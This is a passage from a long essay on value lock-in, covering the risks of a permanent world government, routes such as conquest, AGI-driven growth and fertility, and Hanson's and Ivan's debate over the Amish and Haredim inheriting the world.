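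Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that extract wealth as possible reasons for the rising risk. Of these, complexity is closest to Hanson's theory. According to the University of Exeter's announcement, Scheffer does not expect modern societies to be immune to these problems. The university adds that some past societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but only by reinventing themselves. A government that exists to keep values fixed may be unable to reinvent itself.

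### Collapse without rivals

Many premodern states fell to their neighbours, and a world government would have none. In the computer model in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World*, rivals annex about 70% of states, and the other 30% collapse from within when there are too few elite positions. The largest empires have few rivals able to invade them, but they do not last correspondingly longer, because they all eventually collapse from within. The model assumes that agrarian states have this internal weakness, so it cannot show that a rich world government would share it. But if 30% of the historical risk came from within, removing every rival would still leave a risk of about 11% a century, about 1,600 times the limit.

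A powerful government might also fall with little warning. *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability in a Model for the Collapse of Historical States* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) models factions that choose between accepting their position and launching a costly rebellion. In the model, a little discontent is normally harmless, but it can trigger a sudden collapse once political inequality has built up. The modelled state is least stable when its leaders are most powerful. Lawson and Oak lacked precise historical data, so they could only check that the result held under different assumptions. If the result holds for real states, decades of calm would be weak evidence that a world government was secure.

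Waring and colleagues argue that a society without rivals would also have difficulty developing good rules for managing resources. In their account, groups develop such rules after they have grown large enough to need them. For example, people first built better whaling ships and only later agreed to limit whaling. Competition between groups then spreads the rules that work. Evolving good rules for a whole planet this way would take many planetary societies, and humanity has only one planet.

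They do not claim that a lone society must decay, and they do not see competing nations as a solution, because competition rewards nations for taking as much as they can. People can also plan ahead, which their models leave out. For example, countries agreed to protect the ozone layer even though Earth was not competing with other planets. But a world government would have to rely almost entirely on foresight, including for problems that nobody had met before.

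### A competent government with a bad goal

Hanson used to find some comfort in the incompetence of governments. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he writes that today's forms of government do not seem capable of ruling the world and probably would not last long if they tried. But futarchy, his scheme in which voters choose goals and betting markets choose policies, might be good enough to succeed.

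Suppose voters choose to measure success by a score out of 100. Before deciding on a new tax, the government opens two markets in a contract that pays a dollar for every point of the future score. All bets in the first market are cancelled if the tax is rejected, and all bets in the second are cancelled if it is adopted. If the contract trades at $62 in the first market and $58 in the second, traders expect the tax to raise the score by four points, so the government adopts it. Traders who predict badly lose money to those who predict well, which gives well-informed people a reason to take part.

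The markets only find ways to raise the score, whether or not it measures anything worth having. Hanson fears a world futarchy whose goal is to last as long as possible while pleasing its residents. It might be very good at preventing rivals while cultural drift could shrink humanity comfortably towards extinction. Every generation might report that life was excellent even if the population halved every fifty years, as in the earlier example of low fertility. At that rate, eight billion people would become fewer than a thousand in about 1,150 years.

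The two parts of this goal seem to conflict, since a government can hardly outlive its people. But the danger would remain if machines could keep the government running without them, or if the official measure covered only the next few decades. Adding population to the measure might lead the markets to recommend policies that produce many miserable people. An incompetent government would pursue any of these goals badly, which would leave more time to notice that the goal was wrong. So greater competence makes a world government better only if its founders chose the goal well, or if later people can still change it.

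### One mistake and no way out

A world government could also last for centuries and then make a single mistake from which nobody recovers. The mistakes Hanson fears include civilisational suicide and a ban on settling the rest of the universe.

Whether one government is more dangerous than many depends on how far a government's mistakes spread. Suppose each government has a 1% chance per century of making a fatal mistake. If the mistake ruins only the country that makes it, ten independent governments will almost never all fall in the same century, while a single world government has a 1% chance of ruining everyone. But if any government's mistake can destroy the whole world, as with a large nuclear war, having ten governments raises the risk to nearly 10%. A world government therefore reduces the danger from weapons that threaten everyone, but increases the danger from bad farming policies,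 economic systems and moral doctrines.

After Mao's agricultural policies caused a famine, China began buying grain from Canada and Australia in 1961. If a world government had made the same mistake everywhere, it would have had no outside country to buy grain from.

Ilya Somin, a law professor who favours free migration, adds in an essay for the Cato Institute that people could not escape a bad world government by moving elsewhere. He thinks moving to another country is in some ways a better choice than voting. One vote almost never decides an election, so most voters have little reason to learn about politics, while people deciding where to live have good reason to learn about their options. Voters under a world government would have even more to learn, including the problems of distant continents.

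Somin accepts that a world government might open borders between its regions and so give people more places to go, but many states restrict movement within their own territory. Going to another planet might not help either, because a dominant government might have to prevent unauthorised space travel to stay in control. The control that keeps the government stable in Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's account would therefore also stop people from leaving, which is Somin's concern.

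Somin also considers a democratic world government with a 1% chance each year of becoming a dictatorship. Over a century, the risk would be about 63%, not the 37% he gives, which is the chance of avoiding dictatorship. He considers 1% too low for places where democratic habits are weak, and most people in the world have little or no experience of stable democracy. He guesses that a world government would have much less than a 50% chance of becoming fully totalitarian within a century or two, but thinks the result would be so catastrophic that even a small chance matters.

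### Federal and modular designs

People usually respond to these dangers by proposing that the world government do very little. A reader of Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* proposes in a comment that it should deal with threats to the whole planet, guarantee human rights, and leave almost everything else to smaller units. If one region then failed, others could take over its work. Hanson asks whether keeping the system simple and dividing it into parts that hardly depend on one another would be enough.

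Under a federal design, regions could try different policies and learn from one another, people could move between regions, and decline in one region need not spread to the others. But someone has to stop the central government from gaining more power. Somin observes that central power has tended to expand in the United States, Canada and Australia, especially in crises, and that American politicians often defend local powers only when it suits them. He still thinks federal constitutions have kept governments less centralised than they would otherwise have been.

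A federation might also survive the collapse of its central government, if the regions remembered how it had worked and wanted to restore it. Suppose the central government collapses in 10% of centuries, which would be a good record by historical standards. To stay within the limit of 0.007%, the regions would have to restore it at least 99.93% of the time, before any region conquered the others.

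The regions would also need to agree on what to restore. Regions free enough to correct the centre's mistakes are also free to develop different values, and after a few centuries they may no longer want the same government. A federal design is therefore more likely to preserve a ban on conquest, which very different societies can accept, than a single view of how people should live.

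## The objection that a locked-in world belongs to the winner of a competition

The founders of a world federation would decide what it preserved, even if that was little more than a ban on conquest. To set it up, some group would first need enough power to overrule everyone who disagreed, and groups usually get that much power by defeating others. In a passage that Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill writes that conquest may well be the most likely way for one value system to become dominant everywhere. Advocates of early lock-in instead imagine people in a good world agreeing to set up an authority.

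Defenders of lock-in therefore face a dilemma. If competition tends to produce good winners, there is little reason to stop it. If it tends to produce bad ones, the authority that stops it will probably be a bad winner too and preserve bad values.

The dilemma depends on the assumption that competition produces equally good winners at all times. Someone could reply that today's leading powers are fairly decent, that a few more centuries of competition would replace them with worse ones, and that they should end the competition while they still lead. Whether this reply works depends on how a world government would come about and on whether later winners would be better or worse than early ones.

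### Conquest

In *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony and the Power of the State* (2013), the economists David Levine and Salvatore Modica study which states win when states keep fighting over land. They begin with a society of producers and officials. The officials would rather buy jewellery than swords, but they need swords to collect the taxes that pay for the jewellery. Courts and appeals limit how far officials can use force against their own people. Levine and Modica show that the state is usually strongest when these limits are weaker than would be best for the public. Such a state, which they call extractive, taxes its people too much and pays its officials too well.

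Two societies then compete for a fixed number of pieces of land, and at most one piece changes hands in each period. A society's risk of losing a piece depends on its strength relative to its opponent's. Outside powers, protected by seas, mountains or deserts, disrupt both societies equally. Their disruption matters most when one society holds all the land, because only outsiders can then help a rebellion start.

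Suppose the two societies compete for ten pieces of land, and while both hold some, each is equally likely to gain the next piece. Once the stronger society holds all ten, it loses a piece a thousandth as often as it would in an ordinary contest. When the weaker society holds all ten, it loses a piece a hundredth as often. In the long run, the stronger society rules everything about 90% of the time, the weaker one does so about 9% of the time, and they share the land less than 1% of the time. If strong outsiders raise these fractions to a third for the stronger society and a half for the weaker, one society or the other rules everything only about 36% of the time.

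Levine and Modica find long periods of hegemony, in which one state rules a whole region, in much of the historical record. By their count, a single state ruled China for 72% of the 2,234 years after 221 BC, Egypt for 87% of the 1,617 years to 1069 BC, and Persia for 84% of the 1,201 years to AD 651. The main exceptions are India and, after the fall of Rome, continental Europe, both of which had strong outsiders. England, with about 8% of the continent's population, repeatedly backed the weaker side in continental wars, and central Asian peoples, with about 5% of India's population, repeatedly invaded India. By contrast, Mongolia had less than half a percent of China's population.

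These figures are less reliable than they look. The Mongolian figure is from 1820, centuries after Genghis Khan's armies had taken much of the population abroad. *Survival of the Weakest* (Levine and Modica, 2022) treats China's outsiders as strong for about a thousand years before that migration. It also describes the Song dynasty as sharing power with a northern rival, although the earlier paper counted the dynasty's first 167 years as a hegemony. If those years are not counted as a hegemony, China's 72% falls to about 64%.

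The later paper also covers which kinds of states survive where no hegemony forms. Military elites make the decisions in an extractive state, and commercial elites make them in an inclusive state. Soldiers profit from conquest because they collect taxes from the conquered land, but merchants gain almost nothing. Merchants therefore rarely attack, and if they do acquire a foreign country, they make little effort to keep it, while that country's merchants have a strong incentive to revolt. As a result, an inclusive empire breaks up quickly and the balance of power returns.

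Levine and Modica conclude that weak outsiders lead to an extractive hegemony whatever the military technology. Strong outsiders lead to a balance of power, and the states in it can be inclusive if defence takes real effort. Good fortresses favour extractive states because a small garrison can hold them, so the defenders' willingness to fight matters less. Cannon made fortress walls useless, which helped merchants who badly wanted to keep a conqueror out.

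The predictions match 14 of the 15 periods of Indian, Chinese and European history that Levine and Modica examine, or 12 if they count the doubtful population figures against their theory. But they classified the periods themselves, and only two, Song China and Renaissance Europe, qualify as balances between inclusive states.

The world as a whole has no outside powers, so the theory, if applied to it, would predict an extractive hegemony. An inclusive state ruling everything is never the theory's usual long-run result, which would be bad news for anyone hoping for a liberal world government. But Levine and Modica say their later model stops applying in the sixteenth century, when Europeans began to build overseas empires. In the 2013 paper, they thought the oceans would probably keep both the United States and China from ruling the world, and they hoped the United States would keep Eurasia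 divided as England had once kept Europe divided.

An extractive winner need not rule over starving people. Levine and Modica (2012), in *Conflict and the Evolution of Societies*, argue that war favours societies with the largest surplus after everyone has been fed and given enough reason to work. Suppose a territory's output is 20 times the square root of its population, and each person needs one unit to live. With 400 people, the territory produces 400 units, leaving nothing for an army. With 100 people, it produces 200 units, leaving a surplus of 100, the largest possible. The smaller society will probably conquer the larger one, so war may prevent the slide towards subsistence that Assadi fears. But the smaller society's people may not get to enjoy the surplus. In the same model, societies that do not try to expand, including any that think it right to leave their neighbours alone, also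 disappear in the long run, however strong they are.

### Outgrowing everyone else

One country might come to dominate the world without fighting. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) offers a tentative account of how AGI could make this possible. If all countries grow at the same steady rate, their shares of world output stay the same. But AGI might let an economy turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output, so that larger economies grew faster. Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much. If it did, an economy that started with output Y₀ might follow the equation

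Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where k sets the pace. Suppose two trading blocs start with 60 and 40 units of output, and k is 1/6,000 with time in years. After 50 years, the larger bloc produces 67% of the total, after 90 years 86%, and after 99 years 98%. Real growth would hit physical limits before the equation ran away to infinity, but by then the smaller bloc might hardly matter.

A country would need more than half of world output to do this, because the others could otherwise trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter, though it and its allies together already have more than half. The leader would also have to stop everyone else from copying its technology, which Forethought considers the most serious obstacle. For example, an American AI company could earn a great deal by teaching German workers to build robots in German factories, but this would put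 the robots in Germany. To stay ahead, the American government would have to forbid many such sales, at a cost to American firms.

This route therefore favours certain kinds of winner. A country that values free trade and dislikes coercing its allies will find it hard to hold its companies back. This will be much easier for a small group that has seized power in a coup and runs the government with obedient AI systems. An alliance with a strong shared ideology might also manage it, perhaps by extending the existing controls on AI chip exports to authoritarian countries.

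Potential members of such an alliance might prefer not to form it because of the precedent it would set. If 51 people with equal shares of the economy can combine to outgrow the other 49, then 26 of them can later do the same to the remaining 25. A common ideology could reassure members, and a single country would have a government to prevent such a split.

A lead gained this way might fade once technology stopped improving and others caught up, but claiming resources in space could make it permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the solar system while it was ahead would keep most of the resources within reach even after others caught up. The people it left behind would have had little more say in the result than a conquered people, even though it had attacked no one.

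### Joining by consent

A federation that countries join voluntarily seems to avoid the dilemma, since nobody has to win. It might also select better institutions. Levine and Modica cite work by the economist Jeffrey Ely in which more efficient institutions spread because people move freely to the places that have them. They doubt that much of history worked this way, but a world federation could be an exception if countries joined only when membership made them better off.

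In *Federalism* (1964), the political scientist William Riker argued that politicians agree to federate because they face a military threat or see a military opportunity. A world union could have neither, because no country would be outside it. The strongest countries would also have the least to gain from joining, since they can already get much of what they want alone.

To hold values fixed, the federation must also stop depending on its members' consent at some point. As long as members can leave, as Britain left the European Union in 2020, a region whose values have changed can withdraw and live by its new ones. If members cannot leave, the federation needs their consent only when they join. The United States began with a negotiated constitution, but it fought a war to keep the eleven states that tried to leave in 1860 and 1861.

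### Taking over and spreading

The routes so far all end with somebody in control. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson distinguishes this from a process in which values spread until no alternatives are left. MacAskill's own list of ways a culture can gain ground includes both kinds of process: conquest, but also immigration, population growth and a better ability to thrive in new conditions.

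Hanson doubts that a takeover is likely. MacAskill argues that AI systems could be immortal, but Hanson replies that immortality does not stop competition. Until recently, biologists thought that individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete all the time. Hanson thinks a takeover would require one AI system to get far ahead of the whole world very quickly, which he has long considered improbable. The routes through war and faster growth also require a large lead, but it need not be quite as sudden.

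China's first unification shows that the doctrine that wins a war can be very different from the one that wins followers. A Happier World, in a video script about value lock-in, describes the Warring States era as a time of both war and philosophical experiment, which gave rise to Confucianism. The state of Qin won the wars with a doctrine of strict laws and harsh punishments, but it ruled all of China for only 15 years. Confucianism had not helped Qin to win, but it had attracted scholars and students for centuries, and a later dynasty adopted it. If the first emperor had been able to lock in his values in 221 BC, China would have kept Qin's doctrine.

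A takeover succeeds through having the most force or wealth at one moment, whereas the spread of a way of life depends on whether people adopt it and pass it on over many generations. Neither kind of success shows that the values are good, as the spread of farming illustrates. But a takeover can impose values that few people share, while values that have already spread to nearly everyone need an authority only to protect them from later change.

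Hanson suspects that some advocates of central power expect their values to lose the wider cultural competition. If so, they still need those values to win the contest for control. Both can happen if a group is rich and technologically advanced today but has so few children that it will eventually shrink, which describes many liberal societies fairly well. Such a group has good reason to act early, though its critics are also right to be suspicious of it.

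### Adding the winner to the model

In the earlier model, locking in today's values is worth 0.6 and waiting is worth a/(a + b), where a is the chance each century of reaching the best state and b is the chance each century of falling to zero. Waiting is better if a is more than 1.5 times b.

This assumed that whoever locked in the values would lock in the good ones. Suppose instead that the group which gains control has only a 50% chance of holding them, and that otherwise the result is worth 0. Lock-in is then worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and waiting is better whenever

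a/(a + b) > 0.3, or a > 0.43 × b

The objection seems to make a large difference, since waiting can now be better even if the world is twice as likely to fall as to reach the best state.

However, the best state may also need somebody to lock it in, because without an authority it could drift or lose to a competitor. If the people who do so later are no more likely to have good values than those who would do so now, waiting is worth only half as much as before, and the condition becomes

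0.5 × a/(a + b) > 0.5 × 0.6

The two halves cancel, and a must again exceed 1.5 times b. A doubt that applies equally to every possible winner gives no reason to prefer a later one. The objection therefore counts against early lock-in only if later choosers would be better than early ones or a good world could last without lock-in.

Either of these can be a matter of degree. If later choosers had a 70% chance of holding good values, a would need to exceed only 0.75 times b. If later choosers were no better than early ones but half of all good outcomes needed no lock-in, a would need to exceed about 0.67 times b.

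The exact cancellation also depends on a bad winner's world being worth 0, the same as extinction. If it is worth 0.2, because a selfish ruler still lets most people live tolerable lives, lock-in now is worth 0.4 and a later one 0.6, so a must be more than twice b for waiting to be better. If it is a tyranny worth −0.6, lock-in now is worth 0 on average and a later one 0.2. Waiting is then better if there is any chance of reaching the best state. Someone whose main fear is permanent tyranny can therefore reject early lock-in even if later rulers are just as likely to be tyrants.

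### Can a bad winner found a good order?

A government's violent origin does not prove that its values are bad, because people sometimes create decent institutions by force. American occupiers wrote most of the first draft of Japan's present constitution in 1946, after a war that killed millions, and the Japanese have kept it unamended since it took effect in 1947.

Victory in war is still evidence about the winner's values. If war tends to reward states that tax heavily and expand whenever they can, a world government that won a war is more likely than average to have these habits. Many conquerors' states became decent only because later rulers did not keep the founders' values. Levine and Modica count England as a hegemony on its island from the Norman conquest of 1066. England now has an elected parliament, which William the Conqueror is unlikely to have wanted. Nobody could have made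 that change if the Normans had been able to lock in their values, so reassuring examples from history are little reason to favour a conqueror who can.

### Are early winners better than late ones?

Under the selection rule, a small advantage takes many generations to matter. A group that gains control early may therefore have values that competition has hardly shaped yet, including kindness or a love of art that would eventually make it lose. If early winners have a 50% chance of holding good values and late winners have a 40% chance, waiting is better only if a is more than three times b. If the chance for late winners is 30% or lower, no value of a makes waiting better.

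Levine and Modica's simplest model gives this reply some support. In that model, extractive states have an advantage because hegemonies occasionally fall, and those of stronger states last longer. If the first hegemony were permanent, a society's chance of winning would depend only on how much land it held at the start. A society with three of the ten pieces of land would have a 30% chance, even if it were the weaker of the two. Chance matters less in real wars than in this model, but a permanent early winner would probably owe more to luck, and less to ruthlessness, than a state that had survived many rounds.

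However, the same economists call the typical conquerors of a hegemony "barbarian hordes", groups with a brilliant leader whose followers temporarily forget their own interests. Their examples are the armies of Alexander the Great, Genghis Khan and Tamerlane. Such empires usually break up because the warriors or their descendants come to prefer luxury to fighting. A group of fanatics that could fix its values as soon as it won would not soften in this way. An early victory may therefore spare the world centuries of selection for ruthlessness, but it may also make permanent the ruthlessness needed to win.

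Whether today's leading powers are better than their likely successors is an empirical question. Their own opinion does not settle it, because the leaders of every powerful country can find reasons to think that the right people won.

### Agreeing before anyone has won

Rivals might avoid the problem by agreeing to share power while they are still uncertain who will win. Suppose two countries each value control of the whole world at 1 and control of half at 0.8, because the second half adds much less than the first. If each has an even chance of winning a struggle for the whole world, the struggle is worth at most 0.5 to each, so both should prefer to share. If one country later learns that it has a 90% chance of winning, it may refuse to share, because the struggle is now worth up to 0.9 to it.

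This is why *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) emphasises timing. It argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, and that people must work on some solutions before this happens, including agreements to share power afterwards. It also recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries, so that no single group gets too far ahead. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) puts more trust in existing institutions. It cites the fear that short races may permanently decide who controls the future, but argues for adapting the tools of liberalism to the distant future instead of inventing radically new ones.

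In the model, a settlement that guaranteed a world worth 0.5 would be better than a coin toss for one worth 0.6, even though each party would have given up part of what it wanted. The settlement would make early lock-in the better choice unless a exceeded b, a threshold much more favourable to lock-in than the 0.43 times b for a single uncertain winner.

A settlement nevertheless reflects the power of those who negotiate it. The delegates who wrote the American constitution in 1787 prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. This compromise helped the delegates agree, but enslaved people had no delegates. A worldwide settlement could fail people without armies in the same way, along with animals and future generations. If it were also permanent, no later legislature could correct it.

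### Are competing states already locked in?

Some people reply that the world is already locked into competition between states, so refusing a world government does not keep the future open. They think those who warn about lock-in under a world government overlook this. On this view, each country arms because the others do, and one that stops may be conquered or ignored. No great power will hand its army to an international body. Citizens can change their minds about religion or marriage, but their governments hardly change how they treat foreign rivals.

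Competition can indeed trap people in an arrangement that most of them dislike, and the dangers of arms races belong in b. But such an arrangement fixes much less than a government devoted to preserving a moral code would. British views on slavery and the position of women changed while Britain was competing with other countries. Countries can also change how they treat their rivals. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945, and now share a currency and an open border.

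Levine and Modica's work also casts doubt on whether rivalry is stable enough to count as a lock-in. They argue that a balance of power lasts only where strong outsiders protect it, and reject the common view among scholars of international relations that military competition naturally produces one. If that is still true, competition between states leads to a single power, and leaving it alone could produce a world government whose values nobody outside the winning state had chosen. Nuclear weapons may have changed this, because a country that could destroy its attacker is very hard to conquer. But they offer less protection against a rival that learns to intercept them or outgrows everyone else.

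## Favouring competition while disliking its likely winner

A group can also outgrow everyone else by having many children and keeping most of them in the group. Robin Hanson expects the Amish and the Haredim to inherit the world this way if nothing changes. The Amish are Christians in North America who travel by horse and buggy and live largely apart from their neighbours. The Haredim are strictly observant Jews, most of them in Israel and the United States. In his interview with Ivan, Hanson praised both groups for being reliable and keeping their promises. But he would regret their victory, because neither group values open intellectual inquiry, the part of modern culture he values most. Yet he also wants more selection between cultures, and these groups are doing well under the selection that remains.

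### Doubling every twenty years

There are about 400,000 Amish, and Hanson says their number has doubled every 20 years for more than a century. At that rate, they would number about 410 million in 200 years and pass 10 billion in about 290.

Until recently, the Amish grew about this fast. Amish America's *The Amish Population Has Grown Over 130% Since 2000* (2025) describes growth that would double the population in about 21 years. The Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates the population at 421,200, up from 318,390 in 2017, which gives a doubling time of about 22 years. Over the last year, the population grew by about 10,245 people, or 2.5%, and at that rate doubling would take 28 years. A single year may be unrepresentative, since the estimates come from almanacs, newsletters and local directories. But over 200 years, the difference would be large. Starting from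 today's number, a doubling time of 20 years leads to about 430 million Amish, and one of 28 years to fewer than 60 million.

The Haredim are growing faster than the Amish. Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*, put their number in Israel at 1,452,350 and their growth at 4.2% a year, which doubles a population in about 17 years. By Hanson's method, they would reach 10 billion in about 215 years, well before the Amish. All Israel News reports a projection that they will be 24.4% of Israelis by 2050, up from about 14% now.

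Whether this can continue depends on how many children couples have and how many of them stay. Amish couples have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of the children join the church as adults. With five children and 85% staying, each couple leaves 4.25 Amish adults, so the population multiplies by about 2.1 each generation. If a generation lasts 25 years, the population doubles every 23 years, close to the observed rate. If only 60% stayed, doubling would take 43 years. With three children per couple and 60% staying, the group would shrink by a tenth each generation, even though its families were large and most children stayed.

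This bears on the claim that population growth must eventually speed up because fertile groups come to dominate. Assadi considers the claim unsettled, and in the Hear This Idea interview he recommends *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, a research note by the economist Kevin Kuruc and others that disputes it. The last example illustrates the conclusion stated in the note's title.

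High fertility can also end abruptly. French Canadians grew from about 65,000 people around 1760 to more than five million two centuries later, doubling roughly every 30 years with little immigration from France. At that rate, there would have been five billion of them by 2260. But women in Quebec went from having nearly four children each in 1960 to about two in 1970. Haredi fertility has fallen too, although Cahaner and Malach see little change over the last decade. Haredi women had 7.5 births each in 2003–2005 and 6.5 in 2021–2023, compared with 2.2 for other Jewish women in Israel.

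Hanson could reply that French Canadians were not insular enough. The Amish refuse cars partly because cars would make it easier to meet outsiders, and they have kept their families large in a very rich society. The Haredim, though, have become less insular, and 69% of them now use the internet, up from 28% in 2008.

Both groups also benefit from being small minorities. Only 54% of Haredi men have jobs, and Haredi households pay about a third as much as other households in income tax, social security and health insurance. Cahaner and Malach think increased state support probably explains the rapid growth in the number of men studying religious texts full time. A small minority can live like this, but a majority would have few others to support it, so more of its men would have to work and the culture would change. The Amish mostly support themselves, but they start new settlements partly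 to get affordable farmland and rural isolation, and both would be scarcer if there were hundreds of millions of Amish.

Both groups seem likely to keep growing for some generations, though neither is likely to fill the world in 300 years. But Hanson's argument could rest on any group that combines large families with high retention for long enough, and the world has many small religious communities that might do so.

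### The people who leave

Ivan objected that strict groups constantly lose members to less strict ones. In Israel, some Haredim become more moderately Orthodox, some of the moderately Orthodox become less observant, and some of their children become secular. The strictest group keeps growing and keeps supplying people to the less strict ones. In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Ivan adds that by some counts about a tenth of Americans descend from the Puritans of the *Mayflower*, though very few of them live as Puritans.

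Hanson accepts that people will keep leaving their groups, as some Amish always have. But he thinks that once modern culture is too small to attract them, they will form milder versions of the groups they left, and that leaving the Amish does not in itself make someone a scientist.

A rough model suggests that both are partly right. It assumes that eight billion people have 1.4 children per woman, as in the earlier example of a shrinking population, while 1.9 million Amish and Haredim have five. In each generation, 15% of the strict groups' children leave, join the larger culture and have small families too. The larger culture shrinks for eight generations, or about 200 years, to roughly 500 million people. It then grows again, because the strict groups have become so large that the people leaving them more than make up for its low birth rate. Its share of the total population eventually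 settles at about a fifth.

In this model, modern culture survives as a minority. Its low point of about half a billion people is not obviously fatal, since the whole world had about 550 million in 1600, shortly before the rise of modern science. The model fails if Hanson is right that leavers will stop joining long before then. But he would have to explain why a society that large, with libraries and universities, would have so little to offer curious teenagers from strict villages.

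### What Hanson fears losing

Hanson's historical parallel is the rise of Christianity in the Roman Empire, which he attributes to the number of Christians doubling every 20 years for three centuries. Fifteen doublings would turn 1,000 people into about 33 million, more than half of the empire's population by common estimates. The Christians then discarded much of Roman culture as pagan, and he expects the Amish or Haredim to treat modern songs, films and ideas the same way.

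The parallel is imperfect because early Christianity grew largely by conversion, whereas almost all Amish growth comes from births within the community. Converts had grown up as Romans and brought their Roman education with them. Augustine, for example, taught rhetoric before he became a Christian. People raised entirely inside a strict community would have less of the old culture to bring, so more of it might be lost this time.

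Ivan suggests saving truth-seeking in something like a monastery, which would be much easier than repairing cultural evolution. Hanson grants that digital storage is cheap, but argues that people lose skills they can practise only in a large economy, and that a hostile majority may destroy whatever offends it. He also distinguishes saving old knowledge from finding new knowledge. He expects a shrinking economy to offer few rewards for innovation, and compares this to a community trying to stay good at fishing for centuries while the sea has no fish. He doesn't expect open inquiry to return automatically when wealth next rises. He thinks it gained its prestige from the early successes of science and industry, and that people in the next civilisation may remember it as one of our mistakes.

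Yet an Amish world might do well by Hanson's standards for healthy cultural evolution. The Amish have 3,285 church districts of about 128 people each, and they sometimes start new settlements to resolve conflicts. If districts stayed that size, 410 million Amish would have about 3.2 million districts, many more than the number of peasant cultures he counts in 1700. He expects the Amish would eventually get rich, merge into one culture and decline in turn, but for a long time they might have more of the variety he wants than we do.

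### Four reasons to favour competition

Ivan asked why this prospect troubled someone who had usually sided with evolution and had welcomed artificial minds as humanity's descendants. Hanson answered that his priority is that something descended from us continues, and he would give up a great deal for that. If it will continue anyway, he thinks people can reasonably try to influence what it is like by choosing the few things they care about most. He thinks stopping all change is neither possible nor desirable.

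Whether someone can consistently favour competition while disliking its likely winner depends on why they favour it. Someone who believes that winning *makes* a culture good can feel sad when their own culture loses, as a sports fan does, but has no basis for calling the result bad. Hanson plainly does not hold this view, because he judges the Amish and Haredim by a standard unrelated to their growth.

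Other people see competition as a *fair procedure*, like an election. A voter can accept the result while thinking the wrong party won, so this view easily allows for regret. It is harder to show that cultural competition is fair. Children do not choose the culture that raises them, and unlike a losing party, a culture that dies out cannot try again. People who hold this view may argue for their values and raise their children in them, but they must also accept losing and may not change the rules because they are behind.

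Hanson favours competition mainly because he thinks that, without selection, cultures drift into habits that destroy them. A person can value competition for this reason and still regret the losses it causes. Their support is conditional, since they should prefer any way to survive that causes smaller losses.

Hanson doesn't think extinction is the main danger. If the Amish will ensure that humanity survives, survival is no reason to restore competition. He wants competition in order to save *this* civilisation, which has almost no variants that could last. The Amish and Haredim are winning partly because so few other groups are competing. Hanson would like many more to compete, in the hope that one of them will be both fertile and curious. His position is consistent, though not neutral, since he hopes a different group will win.

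Hanson suggests that society might need 10 or 100 times as many new cults as it has had, since hardly any become lasting, fertile cultures. If, for illustration, one cult in 1,000 succeeded and one in ten of those valued open inquiry, 1,000 attempts would give about a 10% chance of at least one lasting culture that values open inquiry, and 10,000 attempts would give about 63%. The one-in-ten figure may be far too optimistic, because a cult lasts by keeping its children away from outside ideas, and open inquiry exposes them to such ideas. When Ivan raised this conflict, Hanson said only that it was not clear.

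The remaining reason to favour competition is *discovery*. Nobody knows in advance which ways of living work, so it helps to try many. On this view, people whose culture keeps losing should wonder whether it was as good as they thought. But a victory through births shows only that a group has many children and keeps them in the group, not that it is right about science or God. A winner who suppresses inquiry also prevents people from learning anything more from the contest, so anyone who values competition for what it reveals has a good reason to dislike such a winner.

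### Is the reasoning circular?

In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Ivan suspects that Hanson's argument is circular. As he reads it, our culture is dying because it is badly adapted, and we want to preserve the parts we hold sacred in defiance of natural selection, but that defiance is what is killing us. Ivan admits that he cannot quite untangle this.

Only some of a culture's values threaten its survival. Postponing parenthood lowers the birth rate, while a love of old songs probably does not. Hanson advises choosing a few things to save and attaching them to practices that help their holders survive and spread. He imagines a foundation leaving small drives full of music around the world for people to find after a collapse. People who only listened to the music would gain no advantage over their neighbours. If the drives also gave their finders a useful computer, the finders might prosper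 and keep the music.

The selection rule shows why he insists on only a few cherished values. Suppose a set of adaptive practices raises a culture's growth factor per generation by 10%, and each cherished value lowers it by 5%. A culture with one such value still has a growth factor 4.5% higher than its rivals', but with two, its growth factor is slightly lower than theirs.

But rivals can copy the useful practices and leave out the value. A culture that did so would grow about 5% faster per generation than the original, and would double in size relative to it in about 14 generations, or 340 years. Biologists have found that, in the same way, a useless gene can spread because it sits beside a useful one, until reproduction separates them. Cultures exchange practices far more freely than chromosomes exchange genes, so Hanson's advice works for long only if the value slows growth only slightly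 or people cannot easily drop it.

Ivan thinks truth-seeking is useful enough to sustain itself. If so, it doesn't need to be packaged with other traits. But Hanson's view that innovation brings little reward during a decline implies that truth-seeking would not sustain itself then, when it would most need to.

### Forbidding conquest and protecting exit

Another approach is to let cultures compete but restrict how they may win. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a framework within which people could found whatever communities they liked and leave those they disliked. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (Ramsahoye, 2026) examines how the stability of such a world depends on how well each culture passes on its way of life and how easily people and ideas cross its borders. One culture may absorb all the others if borders are open and cultures are weak.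 With closed borders, nobody can escape, and cruel societies can last as long as kind ones. Ramsahoye hopes for strong cultures with fairly open borders, protected from hostile takeover.

Young Amish people may leave their community and most stay, which suggests that this combination is possible. But the right to leave is less useful to someone who has not learned how to live elsewhere. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to end their children's schooling after the eighth grade. In Israel, only 16% of Haredi boys take any of the school-leaving exams, compared with 86% of pupils in the state and state-religious schools.

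This framework would lock in a ban on conquest and a right to leave, while communities would decide religion, family life and most laws for themselves. An authority stronger than any community would have to enforce it, sometimes by entering a community to help people get out. That authority would also have to decide how much schooling people need for their choice to stay to be free. The Amish and their critics disagree sharply about this, so the framework would lock in a contested view of education as well as its two stated rules.

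They also would not prevent the outcome Hanson fears, because a group can grow by having children without conquering anyone, and births would matter even more if war were forbidden. Ramsahoye also raises the opposite worry, that if every culture were protected forever, people might lose any process that favoured better societies over worse ones.

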